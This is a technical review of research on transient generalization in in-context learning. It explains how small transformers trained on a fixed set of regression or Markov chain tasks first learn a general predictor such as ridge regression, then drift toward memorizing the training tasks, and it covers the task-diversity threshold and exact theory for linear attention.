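# Transient generalizing algorithms in in-context regression and Markov chain tasks

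## Training a transformer on a fixed set of tasks

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to carry out a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Given two French words with their English translations and then a third French word, a large language model will usually translate the third. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) starts with this example and asks whether the model worked out the task from the examples or recognized one of the many tasks in its training data. A language model's training text is too large and varied for researchers to tell which.

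When researchers generate the tasks from a known distribution, they know which ones the model trained on and can calculate the best possible prediction for both those tasks and new ones. Much of this work uses either linear regression, where the model has to predict a number after seeing a few input-output pairs, or Markov chains, which are random processes that move between a few states with fixed probabilities. In both settings, small transformers trained on a finite set of tasks often predict well early in training, even on tasks that were not in the training set. Later they keep improving on the training tasks but get worse on new ones, a pattern called transient generalization.

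### How a transformer makes predictions

A transformer takes in a sequence and, at every position, predicts the next element. It first turns each element (a word, a state of a Markov chain, or an input or output of a regression problem) into a vector, a list of numbers that later layers modify. At each position, an attention layer scores how well each earlier vector matches the current one, by content or by position, and computes a weighted average of information from the matches. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a plain feedforward network, then processes the vector at each position separately, so earlier examples can influence the current prediction only through attention. Both kinds of layer add their results to the same running vector, called the residual stream, and a final linear map converts this vector into the prediction.

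Training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error at all positions together. For regression, the error is the squared difference between prediction and target. For discrete symbols, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the symbol that came next. Each sequence therefore trains the model at every context length. For example, a regression sequence of sixteen input-output pairs contains sixteen prediction problems, the first preceded by no examples and the last by fifteen.

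### The recipe

Before training, the researcher draws a fixed set of M tasks from some distribution. For each training sequence, the researcher picks one of these tasks at random and generates a sequence of length L from it. The transformer gets no label identifying the task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this learning a finite mixture of tasks and treats several older experiments as instances of it. The main variable in all of them is M, the task diversity.

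In regression, a task is a vector w of d numbers. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) draws each w from a standard normal distribution in d = 8 dimensions. A sequence from that task has up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a new random vector for each pair and y = w·x + ε, with ε a random error of variance 0.25. The transformer has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it.

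A Markov chain task is a table that gives, for each of S states, the probability of moving next to each state, including itself. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used S = 10 states and sequences of 512 steps, and varied M from 4 to 2,048. They drew each row of each table from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that sum to one. Wurgaft and colleagues also study a simpler setting in which a task is an urn holding S kinds of ball in fixed proportions and a sequence is a series of draws with replacement. The order of the draws carries no information, so the only useful information in the context is how many times each kind of ball was drawn.

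Although the set of tasks is fixed, the training sequences are usually new. Raventós and colleagues sampled new inputs and new noise for every sequence. Their larger model trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256, or 128 million sequences without a repeat, which is about 125,000 per task at M = 1,024. Park and colleagues also drew a new batch at every step, so the same sequence was unlikely to appear twice. A transformer therefore gains nothing by storing particular sequences. Only the M tasks recur, and "memorization" in this literature nearly always means that the weights have come to encode those tasks.

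Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, depart from this practice by training on a fixed corpus of documents generated from urns (which they call topics) and asking how the result changes as the corpus grows. They still consider "memorising" misleading, because the trained model stores the topics behind the corpus rather than the documents in it, and they prefer "specialization". The objection is fair, and it applies even more strongly to the experiments with fresh sequences. But "memorising" remains in use, and it does no harm as long as it is clear what is memorised.

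### Two tests, and what they show

Because the researcher controls the source of the tasks, they can test a model in two ways. The in-distribution test uses fresh sequences from the M training tasks. The out-of-distribution test uses sequences from new tasks, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks but absent from training. For regression, both losses are the squared error averaged over the positions in the sequence, and only the source of the regression vector w differs. The new tasks still resemble the training tasks, since a new regression vector comes from the same Gaussian distribution as the old ones, and a new Markov chain has the same number of states and the same kind of transition table.

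When every training sequence is fresh, the in-distribution loss is the training loss measured on another sample, so the usual generalization gap between training examples and unseen examples of the same kind hardly arises. The gap of interest is between performance on the training tasks and performance on new ones.

A model can do well on its training tasks in two ways. The general predictor ignores the training tasks and estimates the present task from the context, as ridge regression does for a regression problem. The memorizing predictor finds which of the M training tasks best fits the context and uses that task to predict. The memorizing predictor needs less context. For example, four examples cannot determine a vector of eight unknown numbers, but they are usually enough to identify which of a few dozen known vectors produced them. The memorizing predictor is therefore better on the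 training tasks, but it fails on new tasks because the right answer is not among the stored ones. It also requires the network to encode all M tasks in its weights, as Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) note in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*.

When Park and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer at M = 128, its error on training chains and new chains dropped together after about 600 steps. The drop came when the network formed an induction head, a circuit that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. After that, the error rose again on new chains but not on training chains. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found the same fall and rise in regression, using two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights trained at values of M from 1 to 32,768.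 They call it transient ridge, after the general method that the transformers learn and then lose.

In the Markov chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, the loss on new chains fell steeply and later rose again only at intermediate M. During that rise, the training loss kept falling towards the level of the memorizing predictor. Networks trained on few chains memorized them without ever learning the transition-counting method that works on new ones. Networks trained on many chains learned that method abruptly and kept it until the run ended. The diversity threshold, the value of M above which a model still uses the general predictor when training ends, is thus part of the same phenomenon, and it may depend on when training stops.

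Cagnetta and Christensen found a similar curve when they varied the amount of training data. With 512 urns, 32 symbols and documents of 128 symbols, a one-layer transformer's loss on new urns first fell as the training corpus grew, then rose once the corpus was large enough. Each point on the curve averages separately trained models, so the curve shows an effect of the amount of data rather than changes in a single network during training. The two are easy to confuse because, in the experiments with fresh sequences, every extra training step also adds data.

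In ordinary overfitting, a model fits its training examples and its loss rises on fresh examples from the same source. Here, performance keeps improving on fresh sequences from the training tasks and worsens only on new tasks. In grokking, the order is reversed, and a network first memorizes its training examples and then, often after much further training, switches to a solution that generalizes.

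### How the question reached regression and Markov chains

Garg and colleagues set up in-context regression in August 2022. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on linear functions of 20 variables, with a new random function for every sequence. The model's predictions were nearly as accurate as those of least squares, the optimal method for this noiseless problem, and its normalized error after 40 examples was 0.0006. The model could not have done this by memorizing the training functions, because the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

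They also used a setup close to the later recipe, restricting training to a fixed pool of functions while still drawing fresh inputs, to estimate how much training data in-context learning needs. Training on 1,000 functions produced some in-context learning, and training on 10,000 brought the error near that of the unrestricted model. In June 2023, Raventós and colleagues made pool size their central variable and compared each trained model with the best predictor for the pool and the best predictor for new tasks. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023), first released the same month, reports that transformers generalize to a large set of tasks early in training and later forget how. Carroll and colleagues trace transient ridge to that observation.

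Transience became widely known through a classification task. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. There were 1,600 classes with 20 images each, and every class kept the same label throughout training. Three of the eight pairs always came from the same class as the ninth image, so the model could either find a match in the context and copy its label or store the labels in its weights, which Singh and colleagues call in-weights learning. They measured the model's ability to use the context with test sequences in which two classes were randomly labeled 0 and 1, so stored labels did not help and guessing scored 50%. In runs of up to 50 million steps,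 accuracy on this test peaked and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling and the model gradually improved on test sequences that could be solved only with stored labels. Chan and colleagues had seen no decline with the same settings in 2022, but they had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

That result was surprising partly because copying from the context was enough to solve the training task. Singh and colleagues conjectured that the network still switched to another solution because an attention layer never matches images perfectly. In regression and Markov chain tasks, the memorizing predictor has a strictly lower loss on the training tasks at any finite M, which explains why the network eventually adopts it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the harder question is why a less accurate general solution appears first. The formulas for both predictors are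 also known, so one can measure how far a network's outputs are from each at any point in training. Most later work has therefore used these settings. Park and colleagues studied Markov chains in December 2024, Carroll and colleagues studied regression in January 2025, Wurgaft and colleagues studied urns, regression and classification together later that year, and Gibson and colleagues returned to Markov chains in April 2026.

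### Notation

The papers share a training setup but use different notation. For instance, K is the number of tasks in one paper, the number of examples in two others and the number of symbols in a fourth. Below, M is the number of training tasks, d the dimension of the regression inputs, L the context length (counted in input-output pairs for regression and in symbols otherwise), S the number of states or symbols, and n the amount of training, in whatever unit the text gives.

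| Paper | M | d | L | S | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | M | D | K | – | N (steps) |
| Carroll and colleagues | M | D | K | – | t (steps) |
| Park and colleagues | N | – | l | k | training steps |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | D | m | C | m | N (steps) |
| Gibson and colleagues | K | – | N | C | t (steps) |
| Cagnetta and Christensen | D | – | T | K | N (documents) |

Two other letters in the original papers can mislead readers. Carroll and colleagues write d for the number of weights in the network, and Gibson and colleagues write D for the width of the residual stream.

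## The general and the memorizing predictor

Anyone who knew the task behind a sequence could make the best possible prediction of its next element. In regression, that prediction for an input x is w·x, and the only remaining error is the noise. The training setup hides the task, so a predictor has to work from the context. The standard method is Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a probability for each possible task before any of the sequence appears. It multiplies each task's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability that the task would produce the context. These products, rescaled to sum to one, are the tasks' posterior probabilities. The final prediction is the average of the best predictions for each task, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities.

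If s is the context and a is a possible next element, then

P(a | s) = Σ p(w | s) · p(a | w, s), with p(w | s) ∝ p(w) · p(s | w).

The sum runs over tasks w, p(w) is the prior, p(s | w) is the likelihood, and ∝ means "proportional to".

Wurgaft and colleagues define both predictors with this formula and change only the prior. The memorizing predictor uses a discrete prior, giving probability 1/M to each of the M training tasks and zero to every other task. The general predictor uses a continuous prior, the distribution from which the researcher drew the training tasks, so the sum becomes an integral over every task that this distribution can produce. This predictor is general only within that distribution, and a different distribution would require a different formula.

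### Ridge regression and dMMSE

Raventós and colleagues show that the posterior mean of y minimizes the expected squared error, the loss in regression. Because the noise has mean zero, this posterior mean equals ŵ·x, where ŵ is the posterior mean of the regression vector. Each predictor therefore multiplies the new input x by an estimate ŵ that changes as examples accumulate.

For the general predictor, the prior on w is a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood of the examples gives a posterior that peaks where the following quantity is smallest:

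Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²|w|²

The sum measures how badly w fits the examples, σ² is the noise variance, and |w|² is the squared length of w. This is the objective of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on long vectors, and the penalty here equals the noise variance. The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and the estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of their targets and I is the identity matrix. The noisier the targets, the more the penalty pulls the estimate toward zero.

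For d = 8, Raventós and colleagues set the noise variance to 0.25, Carroll and colleagues to 0.125 and Wurgaft and colleagues to about 0.03, so the "ridge" formula differs slightly between them. Ridge is the right general predictor only because the tasks come from a Gaussian. When Raventós and colleagues drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, transformers trained on enough tasks learned the best predictor for that distribution instead.

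For the memorizing predictor, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the M stored vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²).

Here Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that stored vector wᵢ makes on the examples so far. The weights are a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one and gives most of the weight to the best scores. The resulting predictor is the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. Before any examples, it uses the plain average of the stored vectors, while the ridge estimate is zero.

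Suppose the regression is one-dimensional, so each task is a single slope. The training set contains the slopes +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.125. The context has one example, x = 1 and y = 0.6.

- **Ridge** divides xy by x² + σ², which gives 0.6/1.125 ≈ 0.53. This is a little below the observed 0.6 because the prior centers on zero.
- **dMMSE** compares the two stored slopes. Slope +1 misses the target by 0.4, so its unscaled weight is exp(−0.16/0.25) ≈ 0.53. Slope −1 misses by 1.6, and its weight is exp(−2.56/0.25) ≈ 0.00004. After rescaling, almost all the weight is on +1, and the estimate is about 1.00.

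If the true slope is 1, dMMSE is almost exactly right and ridge is off by 0.47. If the true slope is 0.5, which is not in the training set, ridge is off by 0.03 and dMMSE by 0.50. More examples from the slope of 0.5 would bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.5. But dMMSE would put more weight on +1, the nearest training slope, so its error would stay at 0.50 however long the context became.

The same pattern holds on average. The table gives the mean squared error in the slope after one example at x = 1, averaged over the noise and over the slopes in each row.

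| True slope | Ridge | dMMSE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 (stored) | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| New, from a standard normal distribution | 0.11 | 0.41 |

Ridge has the same error in both rows because its error depends on the slope only through its square, which averages 1 in both cases.

### The two urn predictors

For urns, the general predictor's prior treats every possible set of proportions as equally likely. This is the uniform Dirichlet distribution, from which the researchers also draw the training urns. After t draws, of which c(a) were balls of kind a, the general predictor gives the next ball a probability of

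(c(a) + 1) / (t + S)

of being kind a. This is the add-one rule, which amounts to adding one imaginary ball of each kind to the counts. With no draws yet, every kind gets probability 1/S. As draws accumulate, the imaginary balls matter less and the prediction approaches the observed frequencies.

The memorizing predictor computes how likely each stored urn was to produce the observed counts, rescales these likelihoods into weights, and uses the weights to average the stored proportions. If pᵢ(a) is the proportion of kind a in urn i and c(a) is the observed count of kind a, the likelihood for urn i is the product of pᵢ(a) raised to the power c(a), over all kinds a.

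Suppose there are two kinds of ball, A and B. The first stored urn has proportions (0.9, 0.1), the second has (0.2, 0.8), and the context is AAB. The likelihood of AAB is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for the first urn and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for the second. The urns' weights are therefore 0.72 and 0.28, and the memorizing predictor gives A a probability of 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2 ≈ 0.70. The general predictor gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

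The memorizing predictor is closer to the true value of 0.9 if the balls came from the urn that is mostly A, but the general predictor is closer if they came from the urn that is mostly B, where the true value is 0.2. So even when the urn is in the training set, the memorizing predictor can be less accurate on a particular sequence. It is more accurate only on average over all sequences from the training urns.

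On new urns, the memorizing predictor's error can grow with the context. Suppose a new urn holds equal numbers of A and B, and 100 draws give 50 of each. The general predictor gives A a probability of 51/102 = 0.50. The memorizing predictor gives it 0.20, because the mostly-A urn is so unlikely to produce 50 Bs that nearly all the weight goes to the mostly-B urn.

Cagnetta and Christensen found a similar failure in trained networks. They trained one-layer transformers on urns with 64 kinds of ball and documents of 128 draws. At M = 32, the transformer's loss on training urns matched the memorizing predictor's. On new urns its loss was above log 64, so it did worse than a model that gave all 64 kinds equal probability.

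The same two priors also define predictors for Markov chains. These predictors can use either unigram or bigram statistics, so there are four competing algorithms instead of two.

### Why the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss

For any finite M, no predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks than the memorizing predictor. To see why in regression, fix a context s and let m be the dMMSE prediction. When the task comes from the M training tasks, m is exactly the mean of y given s. The expected squared error of any prediction f then splits into two parts:

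E[(f − y)² | s] = Var(y | s) + (f − m)²

The variance term is the uncertainty that remains given the context, and no predictor can reduce it. The term (f − m)² is zero only when f equals the dMMSE prediction. A predictor's excess training loss is therefore its average squared distance from dMMSE. Ridge has a positive excess because its predictions differ from dMMSE's at every finite M. This excess is the gap of about 0.10 between ridge and dMMSE on stored slopes in the table above.

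Cagnetta and Christensen prove the same result for urns, with cross-entropy as the loss. The expected loss of any predictor is the entropy of the memorizing predictor's distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution to the predictor's own. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. In the AAB example, the next ball is A with probability 0.70 across the two stored urns, and a prediction of 0.60 adds about 0.022 nats to the expected loss. (A nat is the unit of information that comes with natural logarithms.)

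On new tasks, by contrast, the general predictor gives the exact mean or distribution of the next element, so the memorizing predictor has the excess loss.

These results for ideal formulas imply that a large enough network, trained long enough on a fixed set of tasks, can always lower its training loss by switching from the general predictor to the memorizing one. They don't determine whether a network of a given size can compute the memorizing predictor or whether training will produce it.

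The incentive gets weaker as M grows. Carroll and colleagues note that, for a fixed context, the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate as M goes to infinity, because the average over many vectors drawn from a Gaussian approaches the average over the Gaussian itself. For example, before any examples are seen, the ridge estimate is zero and the dMMSE estimate is the mean of the stored vectors, so its squared length averages d/M. For d = 8, that is 2 when M = 4 but only 0.008 when M = 1,024.

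After a few examples, the two formulas need far more tasks to converge. Only the stored vectors that fit the examples keep any weight, so M has to be large enough to leave many vectors close to the right answer. The required M rises steeply with the dimension d, because the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with d. Raventós and colleagues compared the two formulas' predictions on new tasks at M = 2²⁰, about a million tasks, and found that they moved further apart as d rose from 8 to 32. They also tested vectors between pairs of stored ones, with M = 32, 1,024 and 32,768. Halfway between a pair, far from any training task, dMMSE did worse than ridge at all three values.

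### How much context each predictor needs

In the one-dimensional example, ridge and dMMSE both start with an estimate of zero, the average of the stored slopes +1 and −1. If every input is x = 1, ridge's mean squared error on the stored slopes exceeds dMMSE's by about 0.10 after one example, 0.06 after two and 0.008 after sixteen. By the second example, dMMSE has nearly identified the slope, so almost all of the remaining gap is ridge's error from noise in the data. Given enough examples from a stored task, both estimates converge to the true vector.

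When w has d components, Carroll and colleagues find that the two estimates differ most early in the context, especially while there are at most d examples. Fewer than d examples give no information about some directions of w. The ridge estimate is zero in those directions because its prior is centered on zero. The dMMSE estimate takes its components in those directions from the stored vectors that fit the examples, and they are likely to be right if the task is a training task.

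Cagnetta and Christensen calculate how much context each predictor needs for urns. The memorizing predictor only has to identify one of M known urns. Each wrong urn's weight relative to the true one shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true urn and the wrong one. For two random urns, this divergence averages 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of kinds, so it is about one nat per draw when S is large. There are M − 1 wrong urns to eliminate, so the context has to be about ln M draws long, or about 6 draws for M = 512 and 9 for M = 8,192.

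The constant in this estimate is heuristic because it assumes that all pairs of urns are about equally far apart. Two nearly identical urns take longer to tell apart, and their proven bound depends on the closest pair. But in the loss curves they computed for the memorizing predictor, the context length at which the predictor had made half of its possible improvement did grow in proportion to log M, for M from 32 to 8,192.

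The general predictor has to estimate S − 1 unknown proportions, and it needs at least on the order of S draws in context before its prediction moves far from 1/S. After t draws, with t much larger than S, its loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the proportions by about (S − 1)/(2t). With S = 64 kinds of ball, the excess is still 0.15 nats after 128 draws. Knowing the proportions of a random urn lowers the loss by only about 0.42 nats compared with guessing equally, so more than a third of the possible improvement is still missing at that point.

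Most of the memorizing predictor's advantage therefore comes from contexts of between about log M and several times S draws. In shorter contexts neither predictor has much information, and in much longer ones the general predictor predicts nearly as well.

### Is the general predictor Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues tested an earlier proposal that a pretrained transformer performs Bayesian inference with the training tasks as its prior, so that in-context learning amounts to picking out relevant tasks from training. The memorizing predictor, dMMSE, is an exact version of this proposal, and at small M their transformers matched it. At larger M the transformers had a higher loss than dMMSE on the training tasks but a much lower loss on new tasks. At M = 32,768 their larger model did as well as ridge on new tasks. From the higher training loss, they concluded that Bayesian inference over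 the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning, which they call "non-Bayesian" in their paper's title.

One objection is that a network may be unable to store thousands of vectors precisely, and may be doing Bayesian inference with a blurred version of them. To check this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each vector in the prior with a small Gaussian centered on it, choosing the width that gave the lowest loss on new tasks. This predictor beat plain dMMSE on those tasks, but the transformers still beat it, even at moderate M. This makes simple blurring an unlikely explanation, although other kinds of imprecise storage remain possible.

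Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian. Ridge regression is the exact Bayesian answer if the prior is the Gaussian from which the tasks were drawn. They also apply Bayesian inference to training itself. In their account, training updates a prior that favors simple solutions, so the general predictor can have the higher posterior probability even when the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss. They conclude, cautiously, that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian given this preference for simplicity and a limit on how efficiently networks learn from data.

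Wurgaft and colleagues agree with Raventós and colleagues about the mathematics. Raventós and colleagues say in the body of their paper that the model is non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution". This claim is narrower than their title, and Wurgaft and colleagues do not dispute it. The remaining question is whether it helps to call the behavior Bayesian under some other prior. The label alone explains little, because a prior chosen after the fact can justify many different predictors. The reply from Wurgaft and colleagues therefore depends on whether their prior over solutions correctly predicts when networks will switch between the two predictors.

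Cagnetta and Christensen's analysis suggests another way to look at the dispute. The memorizing predictor is best if the M training tasks are already known, but a network starts training without that information. Cagnetta and Christensen study a Bayesian learner that knows the number of urns and the distribution they came from, and must infer the urns themselves from the training documents. This learner would use the add-one rule before seeing any documents, and its predictions approach those of the memorizing predictor once it has seen enough. Ordinary Bayesian inference therefore recommends using the general predictor early in training, with no special preference for simplicity.

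This does not explain the transformers that still matched ridge at the end of training. At M = 32,768, the larger model of Raventós and colleagues was trained on about 3,900 sequences of 16 examples each from every task, and a task is only eight numbers. An ideal Bayesian learner with that much data should have learned the training tasks almost exactly and switched to dMMSE. The network did not, so the reason must be something about the network or its training, possibly a preference for simpler solutions.

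## How many training tasks a regression model needs to generalize

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on increasing numbers of regression tasks, M, and found that the networks stopped specializing when M was between 16,384 and 32,768. The training loss can't explain this threshold, because dMMSE has the lowest loss at every finite M. Later work derives an exact threshold for a simpler network, but that threshold occurs at a much smaller M and has a different cause.

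### Locating the threshold

The base model had eight layers, two attention heads per layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream. It trained for 500,000 steps on the eight-dimensional problems described earlier. The learning rate rose steadily over the first half of training and fell back to zero over the second half.

To see which algorithm a trained network had ended up with, Raventós and colleagues compared its predictions with those of ridge and dMMSE on the same sequences. The distance between the network f and a formula g is

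Δ = average over positions k of (f_k − g_k)² / d

A network that matched the formula exactly would have a distance of zero, even if the targets were noisy. The researchers measured each distance on training tasks and on new tasks.

The networks matched dMMSE up to about M = 64, and above that their losses moved gradually towards ridge's, with no obvious jump. The threshold became visible only when the researchers gave the networks more data per task, by raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and then 1,024. For pools of up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the predictions closer to dMMSE, and between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks it also moved them away from ridge. With 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge on both training tasks and new tasks, although one would expect extra data to push a network towards dMMSE at every M.

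The threshold is defined as the pool size at which the effect of extra data reverses. Because this definition is based on the direction in which more data moves the network, a network just below the threshold may still be fairly close to ridge when training stops. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. Runs with the same total number of sequences also reached the same final result with batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512.

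The threshold could still be an artifact of stopping training too early. To test this, they trained a smaller model, with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Training it on eight times as much data did not move the threshold. When trained on small pools of tasks, these networks approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, the transience that Carroll and colleagues later studied. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which a network came closest to ridge grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47. At that rate, a network trained on four times as many tasks should take only about twice as many steps to reach its closest point. Yet with more than 1,024 tasks, the networks kept getting closer to ridge until training ended after 2 million steps.

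This is good but inconclusive evidence that extra training alone would not have removed the threshold. The pool sizes were powers of two, so the experiments could have missed a rise in the threshold of less than a factor of two. The learning rate also fell to zero in every run, which may have kept some networks from moving away from ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues mention the finite training time and the decaying learning rate as caveats.

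They also looked for the threshold in the weights by averaging the weights of a small network trained on M tasks with those of another trained on a new task for every sequence. If both networks sit in the same valley of the loss surface, the averaged network should do about as well as the originals. It did when M was about 8,192 or more. For smaller M, its loss was much higher, so the two networks had reached separate solutions. A network trained on a large finite pool of tasks therefore seems to reach much the same solution as one that never sees a task twice.

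### What moves the threshold

To vary the dimension d, Raventós and colleagues used a larger model and doubled the context length whenever they doubled d. They also raised the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant.

| Layers | Width of residual stream | d | Examples | Threshold (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 16 | about 2,900 |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | 16 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| 12 | 256 | 8 | 16 | about 16,000 |
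| 12 | 256 | 16 | 32 | about 33,000 |
| 12 | 256 | 32 | 64 | about 66,000 |

In the larger model, the threshold stayed near 2,000 tasks per input dimension. This supports only a rough claim of linear growth, because the experiments tested three input dimensions and used task counts that were powers of two. The longer contexts may also have contributed to the growth. Even so, the threshold grows far more slowly than the number of tasks dMMSE would need to match ridge, which grows exponentially.

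Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, lowered the threshold consistently as its strength increased over three orders of magnitude. But networks above the threshold ended up farther from ridge when the decay was stronger, so weight decay discouraged memorization without producing a better general predictor.

Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, as expected if larger networks have more room to store tasks, but widening the base model had no effect. One suggested explanation is that the base model is already large enough for its size not to matter. The distribution of tasks mattered less than one might expect, since the base model's threshold was in the same range when the tasks came from a Laplace distribution.

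### An exact theory for linear attention

Raventós and colleagues measured the threshold but could not calculate it, and nobody can yet solve the training of an eight-layer transformer exactly. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, replaced the transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Ordinary attention passes its matching scores through a softmax to get its weights, while linear attention uses the raw scores. After some simplifications, the prediction for a new input x is

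ŷ = x·(Gb + sg), where b = (1/L) Σ yᵢxᵢ and s = (1/L) Σ yᵢ².

The model learns only the matrix G and the vector g. In a long context, the vector b approaches the regression vector w multiplied by the variance of the inputs, so rescaling b with a suitable G gives a rough estimate of w. Unlike ridge, the model can't adapt this rescaling to the particular inputs in the context, so it matches ridge only when the context is long enough for b to be accurate.

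The prediction is linear in G and g, so finding the best weights is itself a linear regression problem, with about d² unknowns. Lu and colleagues solve it in one step for a fixed set of n training sequences, with no gradient descent. They then calculate the error on training tasks and on new tasks in a scaling limit. In this limit d, L, M and n all go to infinity while three ratios stay fixed:

- L/d, because a context needs on the order of d examples to determine d unknown numbers;
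- M/d, because the model needs on the order of d tasks to learn how regression vectors are distributed over the d directions;
- n/d², because there are about d² weights to fit.

At d = 100, for example, ratios of 10, 0.5 and 2 correspond to 1,000 examples per context, 50 tasks and 20,000 training sequences. Simulations at about this size agreed closely with the formulas. This agreement matters because some steps of the derivation are plausible but not rigorous.

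Their measure of generalization is the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. Ridge has a gap of zero. When the context is much longer than d and there are many more than d² training sequences, the gap for linear attention approaches

1 − M/d for M below d, and 0 for M above d.

On this scale, always predicting zero gives an error of 1, apart from noise. The full formula multiplies 1 − M/d by a factor that depends on the noise but not on M and is close to 1 when the noise is small. The gap shrinks linearly as tasks are added and reaches zero when there are as many tasks as input dimensions. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, about half the signal in a new task goes unpredicted.

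Fifty regression vectors span at most 50 of the 100 directions, so training gives the model no information about w in the others. On average, half of a new vector's squared length lies in those directions. Once there are more training vectors than dimensions (M > d), they span the whole space.

The corner at M = d is sharp only in this limit. With shorter contexts or fewer sequences, the gap falls smoothly as M grows, and for large M it is proportional to d/M, so doubling the number of tasks halves it.

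Lu and colleagues then trained a small two-block transformer with softmax attention and MLP layers, at d = 20, 40 and 80. The gaps for the three dimensions nearly coincided when plotted against M/d, which supports using M/d as the relevant ratio. The gaps approached zero at somewhat fewer than d tasks. This sharpens the contrast with Raventós and colleagues, whose base model still matched dMMSE at M = 64, eight times the input dimension, and had a threshold of about 2,000 times the input dimension or more.

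Part of the difference comes from the definitions. The gap is the difference between two errors, so it can be zero for a model that predicts both kinds of task equally badly, and it doesn't measure the effect of more data. Training also differed greatly. At d = 20, the small transformers trained repeatedly on 4,000 fixed sequences, while the base model of Raventós and colleagues trained on 128 million fresh ones. A small network with little data has much less opportunity to learn individual tasks. No experiment here varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

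### Why linear attention never switches to memorization

The two-slope example used earlier to compare ridge and dMMSE shows what linear attention lacks. The training slopes were +1 and −1, and for these the dMMSE estimate simplifies to

ŵ = tanh(Σ xᵢyᵢ / σ²).

The dMMSE estimate is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at +1 and −1, the two stored answers. Linear attention can return only a fixed multiple of Σ xᵢyᵢ, averaged over the context, plus a multiple of the mean squared target. The second term doesn't help because it does not depend on the sign of the slope, so the estimate is effectively a straight line in Σ xᵢyᵢ. Training can change the steepness of this line but cannot make it flatten out at the two stored values. The same problem arises with more dimensions and more tasks, because dMMSE needs a softmax over the M tasks and the model has only G and g.

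When M is less than d, linear attention stores the set of directions that the training tasks span. It can then ignore noise in the other directions, so it does better on training tasks than on new ones. This limited kind of memorization fades once the tasks span the whole space. A full transformer can still lower its training loss at that point by learning the individual tasks, which is why it can move away from ridge regression later in training.

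The theory also leaves out training time, because it gives only the best weights for a fixed set of sequences. The closest substitute is n. In the formula, with almost no penalty on the weights and n above d², the error on new tasks falls steadily as n grows, at every M. But in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, extra data made networks with pools below the threshold behave less like ridge regression on new tasks. The theory explains why the number of tasks should be compared with the dimension, but it can't explain why a general solution would appear and then be lost.

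### Tasks that vary more in some directions than others

So far every direction of w has been equally likely. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, drop this assumption but keep the linear-attention model and the scaling limit. They draw the training vectors from a Gaussian with any covariance matrix, which specifies how much the vectors vary in each direction, and the test vectors from a Gaussian whose covariance matrix can be different. New tasks may therefore come from a different distribution than the training tasks, which is a harder test than the out-of-distribution test used elsewhere.

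Part of the error depends on how well the covariance matrices of the training and test tasks align. In effect, each direction in which the test tasks vary adds to the error, and it adds more if the training tasks vary less in that direction. Letey and colleagues checked the formula by simulation at d = 120, with training tasks whose variance declined evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest. When the test tasks had the same covariance as the training tasks, the error fell as M grew. When the test tasks lay along directions that were rare in training, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. So adding training tasks can hurt performance on some new tasks even in a model that never stores individual tasks, probably because the model learns more accurately which directions to discount.

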